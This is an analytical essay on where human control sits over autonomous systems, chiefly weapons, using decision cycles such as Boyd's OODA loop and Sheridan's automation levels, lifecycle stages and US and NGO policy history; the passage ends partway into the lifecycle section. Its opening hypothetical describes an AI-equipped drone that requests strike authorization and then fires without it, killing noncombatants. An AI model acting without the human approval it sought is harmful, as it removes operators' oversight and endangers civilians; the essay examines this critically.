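# Locating Human Control over Autonomous Systems in Decision Cycles and Lifecycles

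## Human control, decision cycles and lifecycles

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, carries out some function by responding to its surroundings without further human input to that function. Thermostats, driverless cars and some missiles are examples. Human control over such a system is the ability of people to make informed choices, in time, that change what it does or prevent an unwanted effect. Different people make these choices, which may come seconds or years before the machine acts. Analysts use two kinds of framework to keep track of them. A decision cycle divides a single decision into stages, and a lifecycle follows the system from the choice to build it to the review after its use.

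Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law who works on artificial intelligence, begins an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point with an imagined case. An AI-equipped Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. Its software predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and the operators receive an alert requesting authorization to strike before then. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and two seconds later the drone fires, killing six noncombatants.

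The public argument afterwards is about whether the operator had control, which Trabucco thinks is the wrong question. The operator had a few seconds to evaluate the drone's assessment of who was in a vehicle and where it was heading. Other people had far longer to make their decisions. A campaign planner brought the drone into that area and authorized it to strike in remote places, and by the drone's assessment the vehicle was still in one when the drone fired. A designer decided what the drone would do if the operator didn't answer, and could have made it hold fire. (Trabucco does not spell out the designer's choice, but somebody must have made it or let it through.) An inquiry that stopped at the operator would blame or excuse one person and leave the same default in the next drone.

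### Autonomous functions, direct and indirect control

Autonomy is a property of a machine's functions, so one machine can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. A car on cruise control holds its own speed while the driver steers. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive that set out US policy on autonomous weapons, accordingly covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions on both manned and unmanned platforms. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, divides an engagement (the sequence of actions that ends in an attack) into functions such as finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to operators, ranking those selected, timing the shot and guiding the munition to the target.

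The Switchblade 600, a munition that loiters over an area before diving on a target, shows why the distinction is useful. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, early versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but a person flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive. Saying that the weapon guides itself in the dive is more informative than classifying the whole weapon as autonomous or not, because an analyst then knows where to look for the last human decision.

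Under US policy, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. (The 2012 text said "human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision kept the definition but dropped the word "human".) According to the Congressional Research Service, categories of this kind depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and little on technical sophistication. A fairly crude weapon can therefore be autonomous in this sense.

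People exercise direct control while a system is running, by approving, steering, overriding or stopping it. They exercise indirect control before it runs, through design, testing, training, rules and limits on use. Some existing weapons depend almost entirely on indirect control. A commander who uses a sensor-fused artillery shell picks a target area shortly before launch. The shell's sensors search that area for anything that matches a programmed set of parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell homes in on the first match. The commander cannot choose which object it homes in on after launch.

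Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing paper from a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, locates human control over such a shell in three settings: the target parameters, the area, and how long the weapon operates alone. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is in the area. The target parameters are the weakness, because tractors, lorries and school buses have warm engines too, and a shell that matches heat signatures may strike one of them while working exactly as its programmers intended.

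### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe a person's role while the machine runs. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot act until that person approves each action. A person is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop if they have no role once the machine is running.

A robot lawnmower can illustrate all three. If it halts before each strip of grass and waits for its owner to press a button, the owner is in the loop. If it mows without waiting while the owner sits nearby with the stop button in reach, the owner is on the loop. If it runs at four in the morning while the owner sleeps, the owner is out of the loop. This rules out direct control, but the owner still exercised indirect control by laying the boundary wire and setting the timer, so the safety of a hedgehog on the lawn at that hour depends entirely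 on indirect control.

Among weapons, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril allow a similar range of human control. According to Just Security, they can carry out the whole mission cycle by themselves, so a military could use them with the operator out of the loop. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must in practice make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. If that account is right, the operator's place in the loop depends partly on procedure, which commanders can change without modifying the drone.

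The labels are easy to misapply. Trabucco's drone sent its operator a request for authorization, then fired without receiving it. The operator was at most on the loop, able to prevent the strike only by refusing within about fourteen seconds. A casual observer would say that the operator was in the loop because the drone sent a request. The story doesn't indicate whether the operator knew that hesitating would end in a strike.

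American targeting doctrine may be moving from one of these positions towards the other. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, by Bloomberg reporters who read the document, describes revised principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. According to the document, humans initiate actions at present, but in future systems AI would initiate them and people would monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the two statements can both be true, but how much the official's statement covers depends on which decisions count as critical.

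### What each framework is for

The best-known decision cycle is the OODA loop of the US Air Force officer John Boyd, whose four stages are observe, orient, decide and act, though his full model is more complex. An analyst uses it to find out who acts at each stage of a single decision. In Trabucco's case, the drone observed through its sensors and oriented through its software, which classed the people in the vehicle as enemy forces and predicted where they would be in fifteen seconds. The operator entered at the deciding stage, with the machine's picture of the situation and a deadline the machine had computed. The drone then acted without waiting for the decision. This analysis shows that the operator had to judge a conclusion other parts of the system had reached, a detail missing from the phrase "human in the loop".

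A lifecycle covers the stages of a system's existence, from the decision to build it, through design, testing, training and use, to review and retirement. An analyst uses it to find out who shaped a decision before it came up. A touchpoint is any place in the cycle or lifecycle where a person decides something that affects what the system does. The planner's permission to strike in remote areas and the designer's treatment of silence were both touchpoints. A tester's verdict that the software predicted vehicle movements well enough was presumably another.

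The stages after use belong on the list as well, because what people learn from one operation can change the next, and they have to watch for faults in use before they can correct them. There is some evidence that these stages get too little attention. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten is a small sample from more than 300 projects, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet.

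An analyst needs both frameworks. One who uses only the decision cycle finds a single person near the trigger and is apt to hold that person responsible for the whole event. The lifecycle alone provides a long record of meetings, tests and signatures, with no way to tell which of them affected those fifteen seconds. The operator's screen is one place where the two frameworks connect. Trabucco observes that an operator might respond differently to a system that reports a 95 per cent probability that a target is hostile than to one that stresses the 5 per cent probability that it is not. The operator reads the figure during the cycle, but somebody chose how to present it much earlier, during design, and may have influenced the decision without ever hearing of the vehicle.

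### Where the demand for human control came from

Two formulas, less than six months apart, set the terms of the debate. In November 2012 the Department of Defense required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In April 2013, in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy, the campaigners called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. They named three requirements and added that there might be others:

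- Information: the operator and those who plan the attack need to know enough about the target area, the reason why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that setting.
- Positive action: a human operator must do something to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

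The American formula mostly applies to the lifecycle. It covers what a weapon must be designed to make possible, and the directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and an interface that they can readily understand. Under the directive, a weapon must complete an engagement in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, or else break off or seek further operator input before continuing. A drone that seeks input and continues without it is hard to reconcile with that rule. Article 36's requirement of positive action, by contrast, applies within the decision cycle, at the step just before the attack.

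Article 36 also held that setting a mission's parameters is clearly not sufficient control alone, since no one expects even a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a person setting some. Two months later, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a British minister reassured the House of Commons that although a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode, a person was always involved in setting the parameters of that mode. The minister was describing indirect control, while the campaigners wanted direct control as well. Much of the legal and ethical dispute since then has been about that difference.

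The campaigners did not think a person's presence was enough to make direct control adequate. In their November 2013 briefing, they wrote that someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but has no meaningful control. By Article 36 (2016), their list of elements had grown to include predictable, reliable and transparent technology and the potential for timely intervention. Engineers make a system predictable long before an attack, so the later list covers earlier stages of the lifecycle than the original did.

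Trabucco finds fault with all three of the original requirements. The law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather the information, she argues. A required human action throws away the speed for which militaries want autonomy in the first place. Accountability comes after the attack and has no effect on how the system performs. Her point about speed is a reason to dislike the requirement more than a reason to think it fails to secure control, and she grants that positive authorization would qualify as control. The point about accountability is stronger, at least if control means the ability to change what a system does. A commander can be fully answerable for a strike that the commander had no means of preventing. (The prospect of answering for it may make people more careful beforehand, but then it is their care that changes the outcome.)

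Neither formula has an agreed meaning. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that "appropriate" was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. Just Security reports that the White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were starting to use "meaningful human control" without Article 36's words "over individual attacks", so speakers might mean control over a whole weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. The ambiguity matters in practice for an analyst, because Trabucco's planner had a good deal of control over whether the drone was in the area but none over that particular strike.

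### Who does the analysis, and in what order

Several professions now do parts of this work, usually in different terms. Engineers decide which functions to automate and what an operator will see. Under the US directive, they must also retest a weapon after changing it to make sure its critical safety features still work. Commanders must use a weapon in keeping with its design, its testing and the training of its operators. Legal reviewers examine certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Legal review is the only requirement at those two stages that the Department of Defense did not allow its deputy secretary to waive in an emergency. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026, which calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within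 ten days of the reviewers' receiving the information they need.

Regulators ask the makers of driverless cars and other civilian machines similar questions. Accident investigators ask them in reverse order, starting from the damage and working back to the last person who could have prevented it, and then to whoever wrote the procedures that person was following.

The analysis starts with a single decision and works outwards. The analyst maps the decision cycle, noting whether a person or the machine performs each stage, and then lists the human decisions across the lifecycle that shaped those stages. For each person on the map or the list, the analyst asks whether they could have changed the outcome, given their knowledge, time and means. Trabucco's operator could refuse but had very little time, while her designer had plenty of time but no knowledge of this vehicle or this road. The analyst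 judges last whether the whole amounts to control, because that depends on the answers for each person, and a long list of participants counts for little if none of them could have stopped the strike.

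## Dividing a decision into stages and marking who performs each

### Choosing the decision

Analysts have to specify which decision they mean before they can say who performs each stage, because the answer depends heavily on that choice. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card that the British defence laboratory Dstl helped to produce, uses the example of AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a preset volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. A human is therefore in the loop for the decision to launch, but not for the decision about how to find and hit the aircraft after launch.

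The phrase "a human in the loop" has no definite meaning until the speaker says which loop. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review does so by committing the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This identifies the decision, though people can still argue about which actions are critical to it.

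Listing a machine's functions helps identify which decisions to divide into stages. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish at least four functions in a weapon: mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, and sometimes navigates, but a person chooses its target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to target autonomously, but its navigation, mobility and trigger are not autonomous. Whether a human controls the sentry gun therefore depends on whether the question is about finding intruders or shooting them, so each function needs its own map of who performs each stage.

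Short decision cycles also sit inside longer ones. *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (Lu, Ma and Wang, 2022), which simulates tank combat, describes nested military cycles, the smallest being the fire-control loop of a close-range weapon, with the cycles of whole units outside it. A gun may correct its aim many times a second while its crew picks a new target every minute and a commander revises the plan every few hours.

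*Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) shows how an outer control loop governs an inner one. A motor turns a satellite's solar panels, a sensor measures the current they produce, and a controller keeps adjusting the angle to maximize the current. When the satellite passes into the Earth's shadow, no angle produces any current, so the inner loop cannot work. An outer loop that receives warning of the shadow locks the panels in place and releases them afterwards. A still higher loop can overrule that one, for instance if the change of mode would disturb an important observation.

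None of these loops needs a person, but a person outside an inner loop can still control a machine by setting the inner loop's goals and limits from an outer one. They can correct the inner loop's behaviour only if the outer loop repeats soon enough. For example, a commander who reviews the rules every evening cannot change what a missile already in flight will do. It therefore helps to record, alongside the decision under study, the nearest outer loop that includes a person and how long that loop takes.

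An analyst should state the decision as a choice, with an event that opens it and an event that closes it. For Trabucco's drone, the choice would be whether to fire at a particular vehicle, opening when the drone detects the vehicle and closing when the weapon leaves the rail. The choice of whether to send the drone to the area can also be studied, but it belongs to a different loop that perhaps took days. An analyst who mixes the two will wrongly assume that the operator had as much time as the planner, or that the planner had the operator's view of the road.

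### Boyd's loop

The popular version of John Boyd's OODA loop is drawn as four boxes in a circle. Someone observes by taking in information, orients by making sense of it, decides what to do, acts, and starts again. Boyd was using the term by the mid-1970s, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, and as late as 1989 he still described the process as a straight sequence. But he never drew the circle, and *Boyd's OODA Loop* (Richards, 2020) reports that Boyd's only sketch of the loop, made for a briefing in the mid-1990s near the end of his life, looks quite different.

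Orientation has by far the most components in the sketch, which appears in corrected form in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. They are cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and a process of analysis and synthesis that combines ideas from different places. Richards describes orientation as a set of mental models that predict what our actions will do. Observations feed forward into orientation, orientation into decision, and decision into action. Boyd labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, and feedback from both returns to observation. For example, a pilot who turns hard left is testing the hypothesis that the other aircraft will overshoot, and learns within a second or two whether it has.

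Two more arrows leave orientation, both labelled "implicit guidance and control". One goes straight to action, skipping the decision. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road, for example, hasn't compared options. According to Richards, most action in a conflict should take this route, because a group that shares an understanding of the situation can act without explicit orders. The other arrow goes back to observation, since what people already believe affects where they look. An operator who thinks a lorry is hostile is likely to keep the camera on it and pay less attention to the street beside it.

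The most important part of Boyd's sketch here is the arrow that runs from orientation to action without passing through a decision. In the four-box version, every cycle must pass through a box marked "decide", which looks like the natural place to put a person. An analyst who finds a person there may conclude that the person controls the action. Trabucco's drone in effect skipped that box, but an analyst using the four-box diagram could easily record that the operator decided.

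### Other ways to divide a decision

Boyd was writing about people in conflict, and other fields have divided decisions to suit their own problems. Roboticists traditionally used three stages, sense, plan and act. The robot builds a model of its surroundings from its sensors, works out a series of movements and carries them out. (From the 1980s, Rodney Brooks and other roboticists built robots that connected sensing directly to movement, much like Boyd's shortcut.) The three stages are best for finding a fault inside the machine. If a warehouse robot hits a shelf, an engineer wants to know whether it failed to detect the shelf, planned a path through it or slipped on the way round. The scheme is a poor guide to human control because it has no stage at which a person interprets anything.

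Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. These correspond roughly to Boyd's stages. What they added is that each function can have its own level of automation, on a scale of ten that Thomas Sheridan had devised with William Verplank in the 1970s. In paraphrase, the levels for selecting and carrying out an action are:

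1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
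10. It selects and carries out everything, and ignores the person.

This is the better scheme when an operator works closely with a machine, because it separates forms of help that the phrase "the machine assists" would lump together. It also makes mixed designs easy to describe. An air traffic system might gather radar data with almost no human involvement, offer controllers a few ways to separate two aircraft, and leave the choice and the radio call to them. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so a designer who raises the level of automation at one stage has to recheck the person's other tasks.

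The scale became more famous than the four functions, and people applied it to whole machines. According to STS Roundtable, Sheridan remarked in 2000 that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". Critics object that a single scale can represent only cases where more automation means less human control. Anti-lock brakes are a counterexample, because they release and reapply the brakes faster than any driver could, which lets the driver steer during an emergency stop. An analyst can avoid most of this problem by assigning a level to each function separately.

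Armed forces use their own set of stages, the targeting cycle. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has argued that debates about autonomous weapons focus on the moment of attack and neglect the process that leads to it. In the NATO version, a commander sets objectives, staff develop and check a list of targets, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians, the commander approves the plan and assigns forces, a unit plans and flies the mission, and analysts assess the result. Most of these steps come before anyone launches a weapon. A crew sent to bomb a fixed bunker with satellite-guided weapons may never see the bunker, and other people may have determined its coordinates, chosen the bomb and set the permitted damage.

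The targeting cycle is the best of these schemes when an organisation plans an attack in advance, because it includes the people who contribute from outside the cockpit. It works less well when a target appears without warning and the steps must be completed in minutes, or when a gun defends a ship against an unexpected missile. It also describes what should happen at each step, so an analyst has to find out whether the staff checked the list or only initialled it. For a single fast decision, Boyd's stages are still a reasonable default, with Sheridan's levels to describe how the human and the machine divide the work at each stage.

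### Marking the stages

For each stage, the analyst makes four entries:

- **Performer.** Who or what does the work of this stage: a person, the machine, or both? If both, the entry says what each contributes.
- **Power of the other party.** What can the one who is not performing the stage change? An operator may be able to redirect a camera or relabel a radar track. The power can also run the other way, as when an aircraft's software refuses a pilot's command that would stall it.
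- **Duration.** How long does the stage last, and how much of that time does a person have? A stage of sixty seconds in which the operator's screen lights up after fifty gives that person ten.
- **Silence.** What happens if the person does nothing?

The last entry is the easiest to overlook. At Sheridan's fifth level, action on consent, the machine waits until someone approves, whereas at the sixth, action unless vetoed, it goes ahead if no one objects before the time runs out. The two levels can look identical on a screen, with the same picture, recommendation and two buttons.

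The machine's default matters because it may receive no answer from a person who is still thinking, has left the desk, or has replied over a radio link that had just failed. A machine that requires consent will not act in any of these cases, while one that acts unless vetoed, like Trabucco's drone, will act in all of them unless its designers have given it a separate rule for a lost link.

Requiring consent is not always the safer design. If a missile is about to hit a ship, a defensive gun that waits for approval may fire too late to save the crew. The sensible choice depends on whether a wrong action or a wrong delay would do more harm, and on which of the two is reversible. Delaying a drone strike on a remote road would usually mean a missed opportunity, while a mistaken strike kills people.

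Once the entries are complete, they can also show how autonomous the machine is. The legal scholars Marra and McNeil (2013) use the OODA loop for this purpose in *Understanding “the Loop”*. Their basic measure is how far a machine can observe, orient, decide and act without people. They add that a machine is more autonomous the less often it needs an operator, the more uncertainty in its surroundings it tolerates, and the more assertive it is, which means roughly how far it makes the operational decisions that its mission requires.

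A machine's autonomy can differ from one stage to the next, and a single grade for the whole machine hides those differences. A surveillance drone might watch a border for hours unaided, need a person to say whether a group of figures are smugglers or shepherds, and have no means of acting against either. It would score high at the "observe" stage and low at later ones. Marra and McNeil classed the American drone fleet of 2013 as automated but not autonomous. That classification should not be assumed to hold for current drones, but the attributes apply to both.

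### Four systems marked

The table applies the entries to four kinds of machine in typical operation. The drone column follows the practice that *Understanding “The Loop”* (Marra and McNeil, 2012) described, in which people generally decide when to launch, where to fly and whether to act against a suspect. The sentry gun is the SGR-1 as Firlej and Taeihagh describe it. The air-defence gun is similar to the American Phalanx, which American Security Project's *Hyperwar* gives as its example of a system with a human on the loop. The fourth column is a Mars rover, which also represents other robots whose operators are too far away to steer them.

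| | Remotely piloted drone | Sentry gun | Close-in air-defence gun | Planetary rover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to strike this target | Whether to shoot this intruder | Whether to fire at this incoming object | Which way to drive round this rock |
| Observe | Machine; crew directs the sensors | Machine, by motion detectors; person may check a camera | Machine, by radar | Machine, by cameras |
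| Orient | People, with help from software | Machine picks out the intruder; person judges who it is | Machine compares speed and course with preset criteria | Machine maps the ground |
| Decide | People | Person | Machine; crew can stop it | Machine, within limits from Earth |
| Act | Machine, on the crew's command | Machine, on the person's command | Machine | Machine |
| Time for a person | Seconds to hours, depending on the target | Seconds to minutes, depending on distance | A few seconds | None during the manoeuvre |
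| If the person is silent | No strike | No shot | The gun fires | The rover continues, or stops if it finds no safe path |
| Nearest outer loop with a person | Mission planning | Orders for guarding the site | Switching the gun to automatic mode | The next set of instructions from Earth |

The drone and the sentry gun have the same entry at "decide" because both need human consent to fire, but they differ at earlier stages. The drone's crew may have followed a vehicle for an hour and formed a view of it before anyone mentioned a strike. The sentry gun's operator may have been reading when the alarm sounded, and starts from the machine's report of an intruder. If the detectors miss someone, the operator is never asked to decide. The map would change if the owner added a mode in which the gun fired by itself, so an analyst should treat each mode as a separate system.

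At the deciding stage, the air-defence gun and the Mars rover both act without waiting for a human, but for different reasons. The gun must act quickly because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, and the gun needs some of that time to hit it. The rover moves slowly, but a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. A driver on Earth would therefore see a hazard minutes late, and a command to stop would take as long again to arrive.

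That difference affects what designers can have a system do by default when it can't resolve a situation. A rover can stop and wait, losing a few hours' work, but if a gun waits, some missiles will get through. Undersea robots are closer to the rover, although the medium limits their communication more than distance does. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound travels through it at only about 1,500 metres a second and carries little data. A message from a robot 15 kilometres away would take ten seconds to reach the operator, if it arrived at all, and a line of text would arrive long before a usable picture.

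Marra and McNeil's attributes distinguish these two machines further, and show that neither is simply the more autonomous. The gun needs its crew very little during an engagement, so it is highly autonomous on the first attribute. But it tolerates little uncertainty, because its criteria work only where almost anything fast and inbound is likely to be a missile. The rover copes with ground that no one has seen before, but it is not very assertive, because it chooses only the path to a destination that people on Earth have picked.

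### When the veto lasts only a moment

The marks are hardest to interpret when a person has very little time to intervene. Firlej and Taeihagh illustrate this with two imaginary weapons. With both, a person helps to frame the selection of targets in advance, and the weapon then chooses a specific target. Nobody can override Weapon A after that, so the human is out of the loop. With Weapon B, a person has very little time to veto the engagement, and Firlej and Taeihagh ask whether a human controls it.

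By the usual definition, the person with Weapon B is on the loop because they have a veto. If the veto window lasted half an hour, most people would call the weapon supervised, but a person couldn't use a window of a tenth of a second, so Weapon B would in practice be the same as Weapon A. Somewhere between those lengths, the label "on the loop" stops being informative. Sheridan's scale doesn't help, because it puts every time-limited veto at level six, regardless of length.

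No fixed number of seconds can separate a real veto from an empty one either, because the time a person needs depends on what they have to find out. Five seconds may be plenty for an officer to recognize a friendly helicopter on the screen when they know one is due from the north. The same officer would have no real veto if they had five seconds to work out whether the passengers in an unfamiliar van are soldiers.

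Firlej and Taeihagh add that a veto can be hard to use even when the operator has enough time. Suppose Weapon B begins to engage targets beyond the original selection while it is fighting an enemy's autonomous weapon, and the enemy has no rule about stopping. A veto may save people whom Weapon B was about to hit by mistake, but it may also leave the operator's own side exposed. The operator would need to know which legal, ethical and technical considerations should prevail, and Firlej and Taeihagh found no specific guidelines for this in the US directive.

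The best entry for Weapon B records that the weapon decides, that a person has a set number of seconds to veto, and that the weapon fires if they don't. It leaves open whether anyone could use the veto in that time, which is an empirical question that a diagram can't settle. Writing "on the loop, four seconds" at least lets a reader see the problem, which "on the loop" alone would hide.

### Repairing the model

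Boyd's loop was not designed for marking who performs each stage of a decision. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) repeats the psychologist Berndt Brehmer's criticism that the loop leaves out the commander's concept of the operation, planning, delays in the system and the criteria for leaving the loop. Brehmer's revision, the Dynamic OODA Loop, includes these explicitly. A commander forms a general idea of what to do, staff turn it into a plan, and the resulting orders take time to have an effect.

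Leaving out delays can mislead an analyst about human control. If an operator presses "abort" two seconds before impact and the signal takes three seconds to reach the weapon, the operator can't stop the strike. The four-box map would still show that the operator could intervene. A stopping condition is just as important when a machine repeats its cycle unattended. A drone programmed to search an area until it finds a vehicle will keep searching after the war has ended if no one has set another condition for stopping.

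Delay also limits what automation can achieve. Lu and colleagues break the duration of a cycle, *T*, into parts:

*T* ≥ 4/λ<sub>T</sub> + 1/λ<sub>C2</sub> + 1/λ<sub>d</sub> + 1/λ<sub>f</sub>

Each λ is a rate, so its inverse is a time. The first term is the time for an exchange of information between the parts of the system, and it counts four times because every stage needs one. The other terms are the times for making decisions, deploying forces and engaging the enemy. If each exchange takes 10 seconds, the decision 20, deployment 30 and engagement 5, a cycle takes at least 95 seconds. Replacing the person who decides with software that needs one second reduces this to 76. The numbers are invented and the formula is a simplification, but anyone who removes a person to save time ought to check first how long each step takes.

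The British officer Jim Storr, whom Richards quotes, doubted that the stages follow one another at all. If planning a division's operation takes at least 12 hours and carrying it out takes 24, he argued, its OODA loop should last 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted much faster. Storr concluded that armies observe, orient and act continuously and make decisions only now and then. "There is no OODA loop," he wrote. Richards accepts this as an objection to the circle but not to Boyd's sketch. Nesting also explains part of the divisions' speed, since the units inside a division complete many short cycles during its one long one. An analyst can deal with overlapping stages by recording when each begins and ends, rather than assuming that one has finished because the next has started.

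The emphasis on speed comes as much from how people read Boyd as from his model. Simpson and colleagues take Boyd to say that, other things being equal, the side that completes its loop faster wins. Richards says Boyd never claimed that going round faster gave a decisive advantage. Boyd came closest to defining what it means to operate inside an opponent's loop when he called for action "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". Speed is only one of the three, so on balance this supports Richards. But the popular reading has been influential. HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025) traces Boyd's ideas into network-centric warfare, a 1990s concept of using better information and precise weapons to accelerate decisions.

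Treating faster decisions as better is bad for human control, because it makes every human stage look like a delay to be removed. Delay can be useful, and Richards cites work by Ward, Liker and colleagues (1995) on car design, which found that a company could develop cars faster overall by delaying decisions until it was sure that it would not have to revisit them. Simpson and colleagues argue that an over-optimised command system might fail to recognise an unexpected event and still produce recommendations rapidly, and the faster it went, the further the error would spread. An analysis of the stages should therefore record durations without treating shorter ones as better.

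Orientation is harder to repair. When a machine interprets the situation and a person decides, the machine may already have settled the answer, even though the map reassuringly places a human at the "decide" stage. Suppose software examines 400 vehicles, discards 397 and shows an officer the other three as probable rocket launchers, and the officer picks one. If it was really a crane, the mistake occurred when the software classified it, and if a genuine launcher was among the 397, the officer could not have chosen it. A US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, similarly conceded that an operator who only reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises little if any judgment.

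How much it matters whether a person or a machine performs the OODA loop's orienting stage depends on what is being interpreted. Telling a missile from a seagull is a narrow task, and software that does it can be tested thoroughly. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably assist, let alone replace, human understanding of the strategic environment, and that its spread will make human involvement more important. This argument concerns broad judgments, such as what an enemy intends, and applies less to narrow tasks like identifying a missile.

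Three additions to the map would show most of the problem. The analyst can record the alternatives the software discarded as well as those it displayed. They can note whether the person had any information that did not come through the machine, such as a radio call from someone on the spot. They can also split "decide" into producing the options and choosing among them, as Sheridan's second, third and fourth levels already do. In the case of the 400 vehicles, the map would then show that the officer chose from a list of three after software had classified the vehicles, and had no other source of information.

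Even then, the person came to the screen with expectations. *Rethinking OODA* (2009), a critique from cognitive science, argues that Boyd's loop doesn't fit modern theories of thinking, and proposes a cycle of critiquing, exploring, comparing and adapting. In this account, a commander starts with a mental model of the plan and compares events with it. An officer whose morning briefing described rocket launchers in the valley will more easily mistake a crane for one. The person who wrote the briefing doesn't appear in any of the four stages, so the analyst has to look outside the cycle to find that person.

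## Listing the human decisions made across the lifecycle

The map of the decision cycle is missing the person who wrote the officer's morning briefing, the people who trained the software that sorted the 400 vehicles, and whoever decided that the software should display only the most likely few. The analyst finds them all by going through the system's lifecycle and listing what people decided before the vehicles appeared and what they will decide afterwards.

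The list of human decisions would be short if one person did everything. *Co-Producing AI* (2025), a proposal for more participatory AI development, contrasts the cobbler, who handles every task in a shoe's life, with modern industry, which divides them among specialists. A cobbler who uses thin leather will probably see the shoes again when they split, but the engineer who chooses a drone's camera may never meet an operator who has to identify someone with it.

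### Five entries for each decision

At each stage of the lifecycle, the analyst asks what people decided there that still affects the running system. Every decision gets five entries:

1. The decision itself, written as a choice between alternatives. "Camera selection" is only a topic, whereas "a daylight camera rather than a thermal one" is a decision.
2. The person who made it, by role and organisation.
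3. What it fixes in the running system, in terms that an engineer or operator could check.
4. The evidence it left, such as a requirements document, a test report, an order or a line in a software log.
5. The point until which someone could reverse it.

The third entry keeps the list manageable. A weapon's history contains thousands of meetings, most of which changed nothing about what the machine does. The analyst leaves a decision off the list if they can't name anything it fixes. A national policy on responsible AI belongs on the list only if someone can point to its effect, such as a rule that the drone must hold fire when its radio link fails.

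The evidence entry will sometimes be blank. Engineers may settle a matter by keeping a supplier's default setting, and nobody writes this down because nobody thinks of it as a decision. The analyst records the default, who had the authority to change it, and the lack of a record. In *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues suggest that organisations document intended uses, operating assumptions, test methods, known limits, human reviews and lessons from use. Such records let an investigator trace a planning decision to its effect in operation.

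The last entry often needs two dates, one for when the decision could last be changed at all and one for when it could last be changed cheaply. A ministry can replace the cameras on 300 drones at any time, but the cost will usually deter it once the drones are built, so the last cheap opportunity is the design review. Software is easier to change. In Trabucco's case, somebody could probably have updated the drone's software at any time before take-off to change what it did when its operator stayed silent. The planner could have narrowed the drone's area or recalled the drone after take-off, perhaps until the vehicle came into view.

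It helps to search both backwards and forwards. Working backwards from the map of the decision cycle, the analyst takes each feature, such as a fifteen-second deadline, and asks who chose it. This misses decisions about things that aren't on the map, such as a second sensor that the designers rejected to save weight. Working forwards through each stage of the lifecycle is slower but can find those decisions too.

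### The stages to search

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Dstl, describes a six-stage lifecycle adopted by HFM-330, a NATO research group that studied human control for four years. In the first stage, politicians, policy makers and military leaders settle law, policy and doctrine. This stage also covers organisational culture and the operating environment, and all of these influence every later stage. Leaders routinely revise law, policy and doctrine, so the analyst should note which version applied on the day.

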